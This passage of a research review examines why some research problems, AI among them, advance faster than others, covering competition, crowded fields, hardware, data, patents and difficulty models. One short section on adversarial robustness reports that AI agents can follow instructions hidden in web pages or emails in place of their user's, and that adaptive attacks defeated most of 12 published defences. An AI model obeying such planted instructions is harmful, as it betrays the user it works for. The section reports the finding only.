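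Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. They counted a race when one team had already deposited its structure when another team's came out.

| Outcome | High-potential proteins compared with low-potential ones | Effect of competition, using structural-genomics groups as the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a race | About 10%, against 6% | Not estimated |
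| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter (11%) | Over 4 months shorter (20%) |
| Quality index | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

The right-hand column addresses whether high-potential proteins are harder to solve well. Hill and Stein first controlled for protein size, which reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. They then compared other scientists with structural-genomics groups, whose publicly funded mission is to cover many kinds of protein. These groups publish papers on about 20% of their structures, against more than 80% for other scientists, so they have less reason to race. The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins than on others, while the other scientists spent less time on them. If high-potential proteins are equally harder for everyone, the difference between these two patterns is the effect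 of competition.

The quality result is better supported than the speed result. The database does not record how long scientists spent growing the protein crystals, which can be the slowest step. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the difference in quality remained statistically significant, but the difference in time did not.

The structural-genomics groups were also more than a year faster on average. Hill and Stein think this is partly because the groups often deposit a structure without writing a paper. How these groups worked therefore affected speed several times as much as a protein's potential did.

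Racing can produce a first solution sooner but delay one that is good enough to use. Drug designers generally need a structure with a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or finer (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre), and about 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories fall short. Hill and Stein give the example of a scientist who could reach 2.5 angstroms in a year or rush to 3.0 in six months. If she rushes, another team has to start almost from scratch and needs a further year to reach 2.5, so drug designers get a usable structure after 18 months instead of 12. In the real data, later deposits closed about 75% of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. They estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971.

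They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined a project bound for a top journal estimated a 72% chance of having a rival, compared with 57% for a project bound for a mid-ranking one. Those who imagined a near-certain rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined almost certainly having none. A larger survey, with 8,237 responses, found that competition shortened the planned time in every field it covered, from ecology to optics. The projects were imaginary, however, and the larger survey did not include computer science.

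### What carries over to AI

Hill and Stein would expect the same pattern wherever researchers agree on which projects matter, lose something by coming second, and produce better work by spending longer on it. AI benchmarks make it easy to agree on a target. Spending longer on a project improves the work less if progress depends on a few breakthroughs, as it seems to have for language models.

The effect is also too small to explain much of the variation between AI problems. In the survey, even projects that were nearly certain to have a rival were only about 1.5 times as fast as those with almost no chance of one. By comparison, METR's horizon for software tasks doubles about five times as fast as its horizon for self-driving.

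A bigger limitation for forecasting is that the study includes only proteins whose structures have been solved, so it can't show whether valuable proteins were more likely to be solved. Membrane proteins, which sit in the outer layer of cells, suggest that value is often not enough. They make up nearly 25% of all proteins and an even larger share of drug targets, but only 1.5% of the structures in the database, because they are extremely hard to purify and crystallise. Hill and Stein left membrane proteins out of their analysis.

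### Crowded fields

Importance also makes a field crowded, and crowding can make progress look faster than it is. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009), in *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*, checked more than 60,000 published claims of interactions between pairs of yeast proteins against experiments that test nearly all possible pairs at once. Those experiments have a high error rate, but it is no higher for famous proteins.

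They looked for two effects. First, researchers in a competitive field may be more tempted to adjust their data or their tests until a result appears, which makes each finding less reliable. Second, even if everyone is honest, a false claim gets more chances to pass when many groups test it. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one of 20 groups will "confirm" a false claim 64% of the time.

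Pfeiffer and Hoffmann found evidence of both effects, and repeated testing mattered about ten times as much. Their estimates imply that if both proteins are mentioned ten times as often in the literature, the odds that the experiments confirm an individual statement fall by about 9%, and the odds that they confirm an interaction that appears at least once fall by about 60%. Part of this decline may occur because scientists who study a popular protein closely find real interactions that happen only under special conditions.

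However, claims that appeared more often in the literature were more likely to be confirmed. The experiments confirmed 8% of interactions that appeared fewer than three times and up to 40% of those that appeared more than 50 times. Attention to a topic makes results more reliable when it leads researchers to repeat each other's work, and less reliable when they spread their effort over many new claims.

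The study measured reliability, so it can't show whether popular problems progress faster or slower. But it suggests that counting announced advances will overstate progress on popular AI problems. The bias should be smaller where others can cheaply rerun the system, and larger where a claim depends on one company's private test.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined whether new ideas replace old ones more slowly in large fields, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they measured how unequally papers shared the citations and how stable the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers was. When a field published more papers in a year, citations went disproportionately to papers that already had many, and the list of most-cited papers changed less. New papers rarely became highly cited and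 were less likely to disrupt earlier work.

Chu and Evans think that researchers who face too many papers compare each one with ideas they already know instead of judging it on its merits (*It's all too much*, Physics Today, 2021). A new idea must also compete for attention with everything else published at the same time. If this is right, adding researchers to an important problem could speed up refinements of the leading approach but make that approach harder to replace.

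Age is another possible cause. A young field may try many directions, settle on a productive one, and then grow as a result. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they cannot rule this out. Citations are also an indirect measure of progress, since a list of leading papers may stay the same because the papers are right.

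AI may be less prone to this problem than most large fields. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) calls the hypothesis plausible, except for tools that a small laboratory can test for itself, such as deep learning. Language researchers did switch quickly from LSTMs to transformers. Most have stayed with transformers since, which could mean the field is stuck or nobody has found anything better.

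### Commercial value and AI companies

Coding is the clearest case of commercial value and fast progress going together. AI companies benefit from improving coding agents both because they sell them and because they use them in their own research. But the companies publish little about how they divide training effort between tasks, so it is hard to show that commercial value caused the progress. The rapid growth in OpenAI's use of coding agents, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is weak evidence of this, because the company may have used the agents more as they improved. Code is also easy to check automatically, which could explain the fast progress even if commercial value had no effect.

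METR's July 2025 comparison gives little support to the idea that commercially valuable problems progress faster. Contest mathematics has few paying customers but progressed about as fast as software, while self-driving has an enormous potential market and was the slowest domain in the study. Market size would therefore have been a poor guide to how these three ranked, although companies may put a lot of effort into mathematics despite low sales, either for prestige or to improve reasoning in general.

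Resistance to adversarial inputs has improved slowly despite its value. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. Language models have a similar weakness. An AI agent can follow instructions hidden in a web page or email instead of its user's, which matters to any company that wants agents to handle its accounts or correspondence.

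*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 recent defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Commercial pressure may have been weak in the early years, when few AI systems could do much damage if someone fooled them. But researchers had by then published thousands of papers on adversarial inputs, so lack of attention is a poor explanation for the slow progress.

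## Timeliness: whether the data, hardware and earlier ideas are in place

Money and attention do little to speed up progress on a problem if researchers lack the data, hardware or earlier ideas that a solution needs. Once researchers have what was missing, progress can be much faster than the current effort would suggest, because they can use ideas that accumulated in the meantime.

### How a missing prerequisite holds a problem back

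*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) applies the Anna Karenina principle to computer science. A breakthrough needs several things in place at once, and the lack of any one prevents it. Its date therefore depends on whichever prerequisite arrives last. If a problem needs data, hardware and an algorithm, having two of them ten years early doesn't bring the solution any sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for an extreme case of this:

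C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose an AI system's capability (C) depends on the quality of the available algorithms (A) and the computing power used for training (T). In arbitrary units, A is 100, T is 10 and C is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms. Doubling T raises C to 400, because the extra computing power helps directly and also makes better use of the existing algorithms. C keeps growing with the square of T until T reaches 100 and C reaches 10,000. After that, doubling T only doubles C, and better algorithms start to matter.

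Someone who followed only the research on algorithms would see years of work with no visible results, then a burst of progress that no recent discovery explains. The burst ends once researchers have used up the backlog of ideas, so extrapolating from it would also be a mistake.

### Data

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for the online discussion site Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that AI breakthroughs have mostly had to wait for data. For six of the most publicised advances of the previous 30 years, he compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset.

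| Breakthrough | Age of the algorithm (years) | Age of the dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Chess (IBM's Deep Blue), 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Arabic and Chinese translation (Google), 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| The quiz show *Jeopardy!* (IBM's Watson), 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Recognising objects in photographs (Google's GoogLeNet), 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| 29 Atari games (Google DeepMind), 2015 | 23 | 2 |
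| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

His arithmetic is correct, but he dated algorithms and datasets differently. He dated each algorithm from the first publication of the general method, although the winning system used a newer variant. For Watson's documents, which included Wikipedia, he used the date of the latest update. Google gathered its translation text in the year of the breakthrough, so the lag for that dataset had to be zero. Excluding these two cases raises the average age of the datasets to 3.75 years and leaves the algorithms' average at about 18, so the gap remains large.

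A more serious problem is that all six cases are successes, so they can't show how many new datasets led to nothing. Wissner-Gross also left out hardware. The six systems presumably ran on fairly recent computers, and if so, the age of the hardware would be equally good evidence that progress had been waiting on hardware. And researchers may build a dataset because they already expect progress on a problem, which would shorten the lag even if a lack of data had not been holding up progress.

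He also suggested that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardised exams or write long creative works within a few years, given the right training data. Language models did later pass such exams, but besides training data, they relied on the transformer, which researchers introduced the year after his essay, and on far more computing power than anyone was using in 2016.

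Face detection is a clearer example, because three different algorithms solved this long-standing problem about equally well around 2001, with relatively little processing power. According to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros credits a change in the data, made when researchers realised that the programs also had to learn from images without faces. This is one expert's account of one problem, but neither a cleverer algorithm nor faster hardware explains the breakthrough as well as the change in data does.

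*How small is big enough* (2025) argues that open labelled datasets let researchers put into practice ideas about neural networks from the previous 50 years, but only once computing power was no longer a major obstacle.

### Hardware

An idea wins what Hooker calls the "hardware lottery" if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Charles Babbage's 1837 design for a programmable computer lost this lottery. He never built the machine, partly because he had difficulty making parts precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered several of his ideas about a century later, when they had the electronics to show that the ideas worked.

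Neural networks are her main example. By 1989 researchers had combined convolutional networks, which are well suited to images, with backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each connection in a network. Yet most of the field did not see deep networks as promising until about three decades after convolutional networks first appeared. Training deep networks requires an enormous number of simple multiplications, which ordinary processors handled badly because they worked largely one step at a time and had to keep fetching data from memory. Graphics processors (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and films, could do many multiplications at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

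AI researchers had known since the early 1980s that neural networks needed this kind of parallel hardware, and several groups tried to build it. Most of the working machines were designed for logic programming, the dominant approach of the time, and later neural-network chips were too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market. Suitable hardware came from an industry that had no interest in neural networks, so a forecaster who looked only at AI research would have missed it.

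Hooker admits that nobody can rerun history to see how an idea would have done on different hardware, but she points to a current example, capsule networks. This alternative design for computer vision runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips. A new generation of chips takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so companies design them for methods that are already popular. Problems that suit those methods will tend to progress faster, however good the alternatives are.

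It is easier to predict when there will be enough hardware to solve a problem than when someone will have the right idea, if we know how much computing power the solution needs, though that is hard to estimate. If the same money buys twice as much computing power every two years, a problem that needs 1,000 times more will become feasible on the same budget in about 20 years. Companies can shorten the wait by spending more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate the wait would be about five years.

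### Algorithms that need large computers

More hardware can also make an existing algorithm more valuable. To measure this, Gundlach and his co-authors trained small language models with and without various improvements and compared how much computing power each version needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements cut the computing power needed by less than half. Combined with the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the improvements cut it 7.9-fold at small scale, far less than the 21.7-fold reduction expected from multiplying the separate gains.

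The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with scale. LSTMs needed about eight times as much computing power as transformers to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating the trend gives a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017. At the scale of 2023, the factor is 352 even for an early transformer. Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing computing power between model size and training data, multiplies the gain by 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured in logarithms.

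Researchers with small computers could therefore have mistaken the transformer for a modest improvement. Gundlach and his colleagues think some algorithms may perform worse than others at small scale but better at large scale. If so, a solution may already exist in the literature, unrecognised because nobody has had enough computing power to test it at large scale.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older algorithm researchers compare against. Suppose a company trains larger transformers every year, all with the same improvement that halves the compute they need. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage increases with size. The growth rate is zero if researchers compare them with ordinary transformers of the same size, because the company's models are always twice as efficient.

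The large figures are uncertain. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 are long extrapolations, and a small error in the trend would change them considerably. Researchers also know less about tuning large LSTMs, which may exaggerate the transformer's advantage.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed published results and reached a different conclusion. Their statistical models allowed algorithms to become more valuable with scale, but the effect was negligible. They estimated the transformer's advantage at about 60-fold, close to the 77-fold that Gundlach and his co-authors give for 2017, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether it keeps growing. Direct experiments can test this better than historical data, in which newer algorithms usually ran on larger computers and the effects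 of algorithms and scale are hard to separate, though experiments on such small models can't settle the question either.

Even if the effect is real, computing power may not be a strict prerequisite. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. With less hardware, they might have found improvements that work at small scale instead.

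Hardware has also mattered outside neural networks. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. This fits her later survey, in which published AI researchers rated falling computing costs as more important than researcher effort.

### Earlier ideas

It is harder to tell whether the necessary ideas are in place, since nobody can list the ideas a solution needs before finding it. But if several people independently reach the same idea at about the same time, its prerequisites were probably available to all of them. The three face detection algorithms fit this pattern, although they were different solutions to the same problem rather than the same idea.

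The time between discoveries also depends on how many groups are looking. Suppose an idea has become possible and each research group has a 10% chance per year of finding it. On average, the second discovery comes about six months after the first if there are 20 groups, and ten years after if there are two. Near-simultaneous discoveries in a crowded field may therefore be stronger evidence of attention than of timeliness.

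Researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, and again in 1976 and 1988, according to Hooker. The long gaps suggest that the idea was within reach throughout, but that few people were looking for it or could use it. When researchers keep rediscovering an idea that nobody uses, some other prerequisite is probably missing. However, a few well-known cases can't show how often independent discovery comes before rapid progress.

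### Patents as a measure of timeliness

Patent citations allow a much larger test. US law requires applicants to cite the earlier inventions that theirs builds on, so the citations show which inventions depend on which. In 2015 Benson and Magee compared 28 technologies and found that those whose patents were more recent and drew citations sooner had improved faster. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee later found a better predictor, based on how central a technology's patents are in the whole citation network.

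They began with measurements of how fast 30 technologies had actually improved. For each technology they took record-breaking values of a performance measure, such as data transmitted per dollar, and fitted the curve

q(t) = q(0) · e^(kt)

*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists exponential improvement rates per year from 0.012 for hybrid corn to 0.651 for optical telecommunications. At these rates, performance grew about 1% a year in hybrid corn and 92% a year in optical telecommunications.

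To measure centrality, they counted how many chains of citations pass through each patent. If five chains lead into a patent and eight lead out, 40 pass through it. They then shuffled the citations 1,000 times, keeping the number and age of each patent's citations the same, to find out how central it would have been by chance. Finally, they ranked it against other patents from the same year on a scale from 0 to 1. With X as a technology's average score, the fitted formula is approximately

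k = e^(6.2X − 5.0)

A technology with a score of 0.3 has an estimated k of about 0.04, and one with a score of 0.7 about 0.5. (The full formula includes a small statistical correction.) Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, report that centrality correlates at 0.8 with the logarithm of k and so explains 64% of its variance.

Individual estimates can still be far off. In Triulzi and Magee's data, the estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 technologies, but it is three times the measured rate for electronic computation and less than half the measured rate for genome sequencing.

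Singh and colleagues think central technologies may improve faster because they can draw on advances made elsewhere. If so, centrality measures timeliness, since it shows how well earlier ideas from other fields meet a technology's needs. But fast improvement may also make a technology more central, because inventors in other fields make more use of technologies that are improving quickly. Calculating centrality from the older patents that a technology cites reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

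### Patent counts and improvement

Singh and colleagues applied the method to 1,757 technologies, which cover 97% of US patents granted from 1976 to mid-2015. The average estimated rate, k, was 0.19. The 20 fastest technologies were all related to software, and the slowest included candles and tool handles. The number of patents in a technology explained only about 2% of the variation in its estimated rate. Singh and colleagues took this as evidence that research effort within a technology matters much less than ideas from outside it.

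The evidence for this is weaker than the number of technologies suggests. Singh and colleagues calculated the new improvement rates from centrality rather than measuring them, and they had already adjusted centrality so that the size of a patent class would not affect it. Patent counts could still have been related to the calculated rates, since technologies don't coincide exactly with patent classes, but the result is mainly about how patent counts relate to centrality. The software rates are especially doubtful because they go up to 2.29, more than three times the highest measured rate, and the original 30 technologies included no software.

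Measured rates of improvement provide some support. Singh and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Magee and others, which found that performance kept improving exponentially even when the number of patents did not. Magnetic resonance imaging improved about five times as fast as wind power (k of 0.475 against 0.092). But *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee, 2024) counts fewer patents for imaging than for wind power (1,769 against 2,493).

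Attention could still affect progress, because in the growth formula long-run progress depends on how fast effort grows, not on the total number of patents. The 2016 result is harder to reconcile with the formula, but ideas from other fields could explain it, because they are a form of effort that a technology's own patent count leaves out.

### AI subfields ranked by their patents

Rezazadegan and his co-authors used the same method to rank AI applications and, separately, AI techniques. They found 19,978 AI patents granted up to September 2020, sorted them by keyword, and estimated k from the centrality of the patents cited in them.

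| Application | Estimated k | Technique | Estimated k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language generation | 1.96 | Rule-based machine learning | 0.92 |
| Predictive analytics | 1.38 | Multi-task learning | 0.86 |
| Dialogue | 1.20 | Cognitive modelling | 0.73 |
| Sentiment analysis | 1.15 | Logic programming | 0.73 |
| Distributed AI | 0.92 | Meta-learning | 0.69 |
| Knowledge representation | 0.76 | Semi-supervised learning | 0.65 |
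| Speech processing | 0.72 | Transfer learning | Average or lower |
| Autonomous vehicles | 0.66 | Reinforcement learning | Average or lower |
| Robotics | 0.59 | Neural networks and deep learning | Below average |
| Computer vision | 0.47 | | |
| Signal separation | 0.27 | | |
| Brain-computer interfaces | 0.10 | | |

The ranking of applications has held up fairly well. Language generation and dialogue have since advanced extremely fast. The journal received the first version of Rezazadegan and colleagues' paper in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although they may have revised the ranking before publication in 2024. The ranking put autonomous vehicles well below language, which agrees with METR's finding that self-driving progressed more slowly than software or mathematics. Most of the other applications have no comparable measure of progress. The rates are not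 credible as measurements, because a k of 1.96 is three times the highest k in the data behind the formula and means a seven-fold improvement every year.

The ranking of techniques did much worse. Rule-based machine learning, which searches for separate rules that each cover part of the data, came first, and deep learning ranked below average. Since then, nearly all of the best-known advances in AI have used deep learning, including those in language generation, the top-ranked application. Rezazadegan and his colleagues argued that deep learning's need for computing power would slow it down, citing an estimate that doubling performance takes about 500 times as much computing. But companies kept paying for larger computers.

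Patents are also a poor record of research on AI techniques. Researchers often publish new methods openly or release them as free software, and patent records lag years behind. Rezazadegan and his colleagues acknowledge this and say that their results apply mainly to industrial AI. If the abstract and claims of a patent on a language product don't mention deep learning, the patent may count towards language generation but not deep learning, even though deep learning made the product possible.

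## Difficulty: what makes a problem slow, and how to estimate it in advance

Even when the necessary data, hardware and earlier ideas exist, some problems take far more work than others. Nobody can measure that work in advance, but a forecaster can look for features that tend to make problems hard, such as parts that depend on one another, or treat the difficulty as unknown and estimate it from the effort spent so far.

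### Parts that depend on one another

Improving one part of a machine often makes another part worse. A stronger engine may overload the gearbox, so engineers have to improve both together. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a model in which such dependencies determine how fast a technology improves.

In the model, a technology has n components, each with its own cost. Changing any component affects the costs of d components, including itself. Every attempt at innovation follows the same steps:

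1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components that depend on it.
3. Draw a new cost for each of them at random.
4. Keep the new costs if they add up to less than the old ones. Otherwise, discard them all.

Suppose new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and every component now costs 0.1. If d is 1, a random change is an improvement 10% of the time. If d is 3, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 220 attempts.

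Improvements become rarer and smaller as costs fall. After many attempts, the average total cost follows a power law:

c(t) ∝ t^(−α), where α = 1 / (γ · d*)

Here c is the total cost and t is the number of attempts so far. The learning exponent α is the percentage by which cost falls for each 1% rise in the number of attempts. The symbol γ is the difficulty of improving a single component. It equals 1 when new costs are spread evenly, as in the example, and is higher when low costs are rarer. The design complexity d* equals d if every component affects the same number of others.

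With γ at 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts in total if d* is 1, eight times as many if it is 3, and 32 times as many if it is 5. When d* is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost to about 80% of its previous level, which is typical of real technologies if cumulative production stands in for attempts.

The number of components, n, doesn't appear in the formula for α. A larger n only prolongs the slow start. A big system with nearly independent parts can therefore improve faster in the long run than a small one whose parts all affect each other.

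In real designs, some components have more dependencies than others. A component can get cheaper when engineers change it directly or when they change another component that affects it, and how fast its cost falls depends on whichever of these changes involves the fewest components. The slowest component eventually makes up most of the total cost, so it determines d* for the whole technology. McNerney and his colleagues simulated a seven-component design with one bottleneck, and its cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. In another design, four components were equally slow, and the cost fell steadily. A long period without progress may therefore mean that a single bottleneck is limiting progress, and a forecaster who extrapolates from that period will miss the sudden improvement that follows.

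The model also connects difficulty with the returns to research effort. If researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1 in the growth formula), α equals r. Research effort that grows 20% a year then produces long-run improvement of 20% a year if d* is 1, but only 5% if d* is 4.

McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that real engineers don't make changes at random and can redesign a product so that its parts depend less on each other. The model is also awkward to apply to AI, because training a neural network adjusts all its connections together, so it isn't clear what the components are.

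### Counting dependencies in patents

A direct test would count the dependencies in real technologies and check whether those with more dependencies improve more slowly. Engineers can map dependencies by interviewing the people who worked on each part, but this is expensive. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, found a published map for only one technology whose rate of improvement they knew, so they counted words in patents instead.

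One study searched the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 technologies for six words that often signal interference between parts of a design: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". Per 100,000 words, these appeared most in patents for aircraft and electric power transmission, and least in patents for CT scanners and superconductors.

The theory predicts that the rate of improvement is proportional to 1/d. Basnet and Magee therefore compared the measured rates, which ranged from 3% to 65% a year, with the inverse of the word count. The correlation was +0.56 (p = 0.002), so the word count explains about 31% of the variation in the rates.

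The word count is a crude measure because inventors use these words for problems of every kind, including the faults of earlier inventions. Patents in a slow, mature field may have more earlier designs to criticise, so slow progress could be the cause of a high count rather than its result. The count also didn't work for genome sequencing, because chemical formulas fill much of the text of those patents, and Basnet and Magee had to leave it out. They checked their result on 20 random groups of 14 technologies and got correlations between 0.41 and 0.81. This isn't independent confirmation, because the groups all came from the same 27 technologies and overlapped heavily.

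There is also a physical reason to expect dependencies to matter. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with high-power machines such as jet engines. High power creates strong side effects, and limits on weight and size force designers to give each part several jobs. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate their parts from each other. If Whitney is right, problems that involve moving heavy objects should progress more slowly than those that involve only information. METR's results for self-driving and mathematics fit this prediction.

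### When the difficulty is unknown

Forecasters often can't tell whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or 100,000. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) and its accompanying essays propose a simple model for such cases. The model assumes that a problem remains completely unsolved until the total work reaches some threshold, called its difficulty. It uses a log-uniform prior for the difficulty, which means that every order of magnitude within a plausible range is equally likely. For example, the solution is as likely to take between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000.

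Suppose that researchers have spent x researcher-years without success, and that the upper limit of the range is b. The difficulty must then lie between x and b. The chance that a further e researcher-years will solve the problem is the share of this range that they cover on a logarithmic scale:

P = ln((x + e)/x) / ln(b/x)

The table uses an upper limit of 100,000 researcher-years.

| Researcher-years already spent (x) | Chance that 100 more solve the problem | Chance that doubling the total solves it |
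|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 30% |

An extra 100 researcher-years multiply the total work by 11 on a problem that has had ten, but by only 1.1 on one that has had 1,000. The right-hand column rises because the model assumes that 100,000 researcher-years are always enough to solve a problem, so one that is still unsolved after a lot of work must be solved in the small range that remains. This assumption is a reason to distrust the formula near the upper limit.

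A mistake about the upper limit matters much less when x is small. If b is really 10 million, the 26% in the top row falls only to 17%. If a problem may be impossible, the forecaster also has to multiply the result by the chance that a solution exists.

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns against replacing the range of possible difficulties with a single best guess. Suppose that experts think a problem needs 1,000 researcher-years and that researchers have already spent 900. The log-uniform model puts the chance that another 100 will solve it at only about 2%, although the experts' estimate implies that they will. The post notes that the model is simplified, since partial solutions often have some value.

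The model suits only people who know very little about the problem. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a routine part known to take 1,000 units of work. The total can't be less than 1,000, however lucky the researchers are with the rest. Many AI problems have a known minimum of this kind, such as the work of collecting data or the price of a large training run.

Forecasts can also differ greatly depending on how forecasters measure effort. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used related methods to estimate when researchers might build artificial general intelligence, and counted past effort in years, researchers and computing power. At recent growth rates, the total work done by human researchers doubles about every 18 years, while the total computing power used to train notable models doubles about every six months. If computing power is the right measure, decades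 of past failure are only weak evidence of difficulty, because nearly all the effort is recent.

### What past failure shows

Failure may mean that the problem is hard or that researchers chose a bad approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can't tell which. In the model, each approach is either valid or flawed, and a valid one succeeds sooner if the problem is easy.

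When a second approach to a problem fails, it can become more likely that the first was a good idea that needed more time. Suppose a researcher has two approaches, A and B, each with a 50% chance of being valid, and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. A valid approach produces solutions at a rate of one per year if the problem is easy and one per ten years if it is hard. After two years of failure with A, the chance that A is valid drops to 32%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises to 62%. After two more years of failure with B, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 72%, and the chance that A is valid goes back up to 36%.

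The best strategy in Wu's model is therefore to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. If the difficulty were known, the researcher would never return to an abandoned approach. A forecaster should be cautious about assuming that an abandoned approach won't work, especially when the alternatives have failed too.

Easy problems tend to be solved first, so a field's early successes make its future progress look faster than it will be. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and assumed that researchers divide their effort equally among the unsolved problems. The first 1,000 units of work solve 58 problems, and the next 1,000 solve only 23. He argues that if difficulties are spread over many orders of magnitude, each doubling of total effort should solve about the same number of problems.

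### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

We can check these ideas against mathematical conjectures, because the dates when mathematicians posed and resolved them are usually on record. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal analysed a list that the research group AI Impacts compiled from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. She used the Kaplan-Meier method, which accounts for conjectures that are still open. Leaving those out would have made conjectures seem quicker to resolve than they are.

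The share of conjectures still open falls roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. An open conjecture therefore has about a 6% chance of being resolved in any given decade, whether it is 20 or 200 years old.

This can be consistent with past failure being evidence of difficulty. If mathematicians put the same effort into a conjecture every year, their chance of resolving it in a given year should decline as it gets older, but Cotton-Barratt shows that exponentially growing effort can cancel this decline. If the effort spent on a typical conjecture grows 2% a year, for example, the total doubles about every 35 years, and Bergal's half-life implies that during each doubling mathematicians resolve just under a fifth of the conjectures still open.

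The data are therefore consistent with conjectures varying widely in difficulty, but the same curve would appear if all conjectures were equally hard and effort stayed constant. We would need to know how much work went into each conjecture to tell these explanations apart, and the list gives only dates.

The list is also a biased sample, as Bergal points out. Conjectures may become famous because they are hard, and people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually proved it. A conjecture resolved within months may never get a Wikipedia article, so the list may leave out the early successes that the log-uniform model predicts. The rate may also be changing, since AI models have begun to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports.

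A half-life of 117 years would be a poor starting estimate for most AI problems, because researchers tend to build benchmarks for abilities that seem within reach. It may work better for open theoretical questions about AI.

### How long a task takes people

A more specific sign of difficulty is the time that a task takes a skilled human, which METR's time horizons use to predict whether an AI system will succeed. One reason it might work is that longer tasks have more steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about half of all 69-step tasks but only a quarter of 138-step ones. (This assumes that a single mistake ruins the task.)

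How long a task takes humans predicts model success well on METR's software tasks and even better on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench. METR suspects that LiveCodeBench's hard problems are not just longer but also harder in other ways. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, human time seemed to matter a lot for the older GPT-4 Turbo but very little for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of them correctly. The questions that a strong model still gets wrong may be unusual in some way or have errors in the answer key.

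Substitutes for human time predict difficulty less well. GPT-4o's score on LongVideoBench fell by only 10% between the shortest videos and the longest, which last up to an hour. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real effect, METR tested GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. The length of the relevant footage made no clear difference either. This makes sense if a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. On a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with how much the job paid.

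How long a task takes people is also a poor guide to its difficulty for AI when comparing different kinds of task. In 2025, the leading models did better on mathematics problems that take people an hour than on computer tasks that take a few minutes.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of mismatch, now known as Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, he wrote, but it was hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He argued that this was because evolution had improved our senses and movements over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. We find seeing and walking easy only because we are so good at them.

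The part about perception has held up poorly. Programs could recognise objects in photographs well by 2014, long before language models could solve contest mathematics. The part about movement has more support, since self-driving progressed the most slowly of the domains METR compared.

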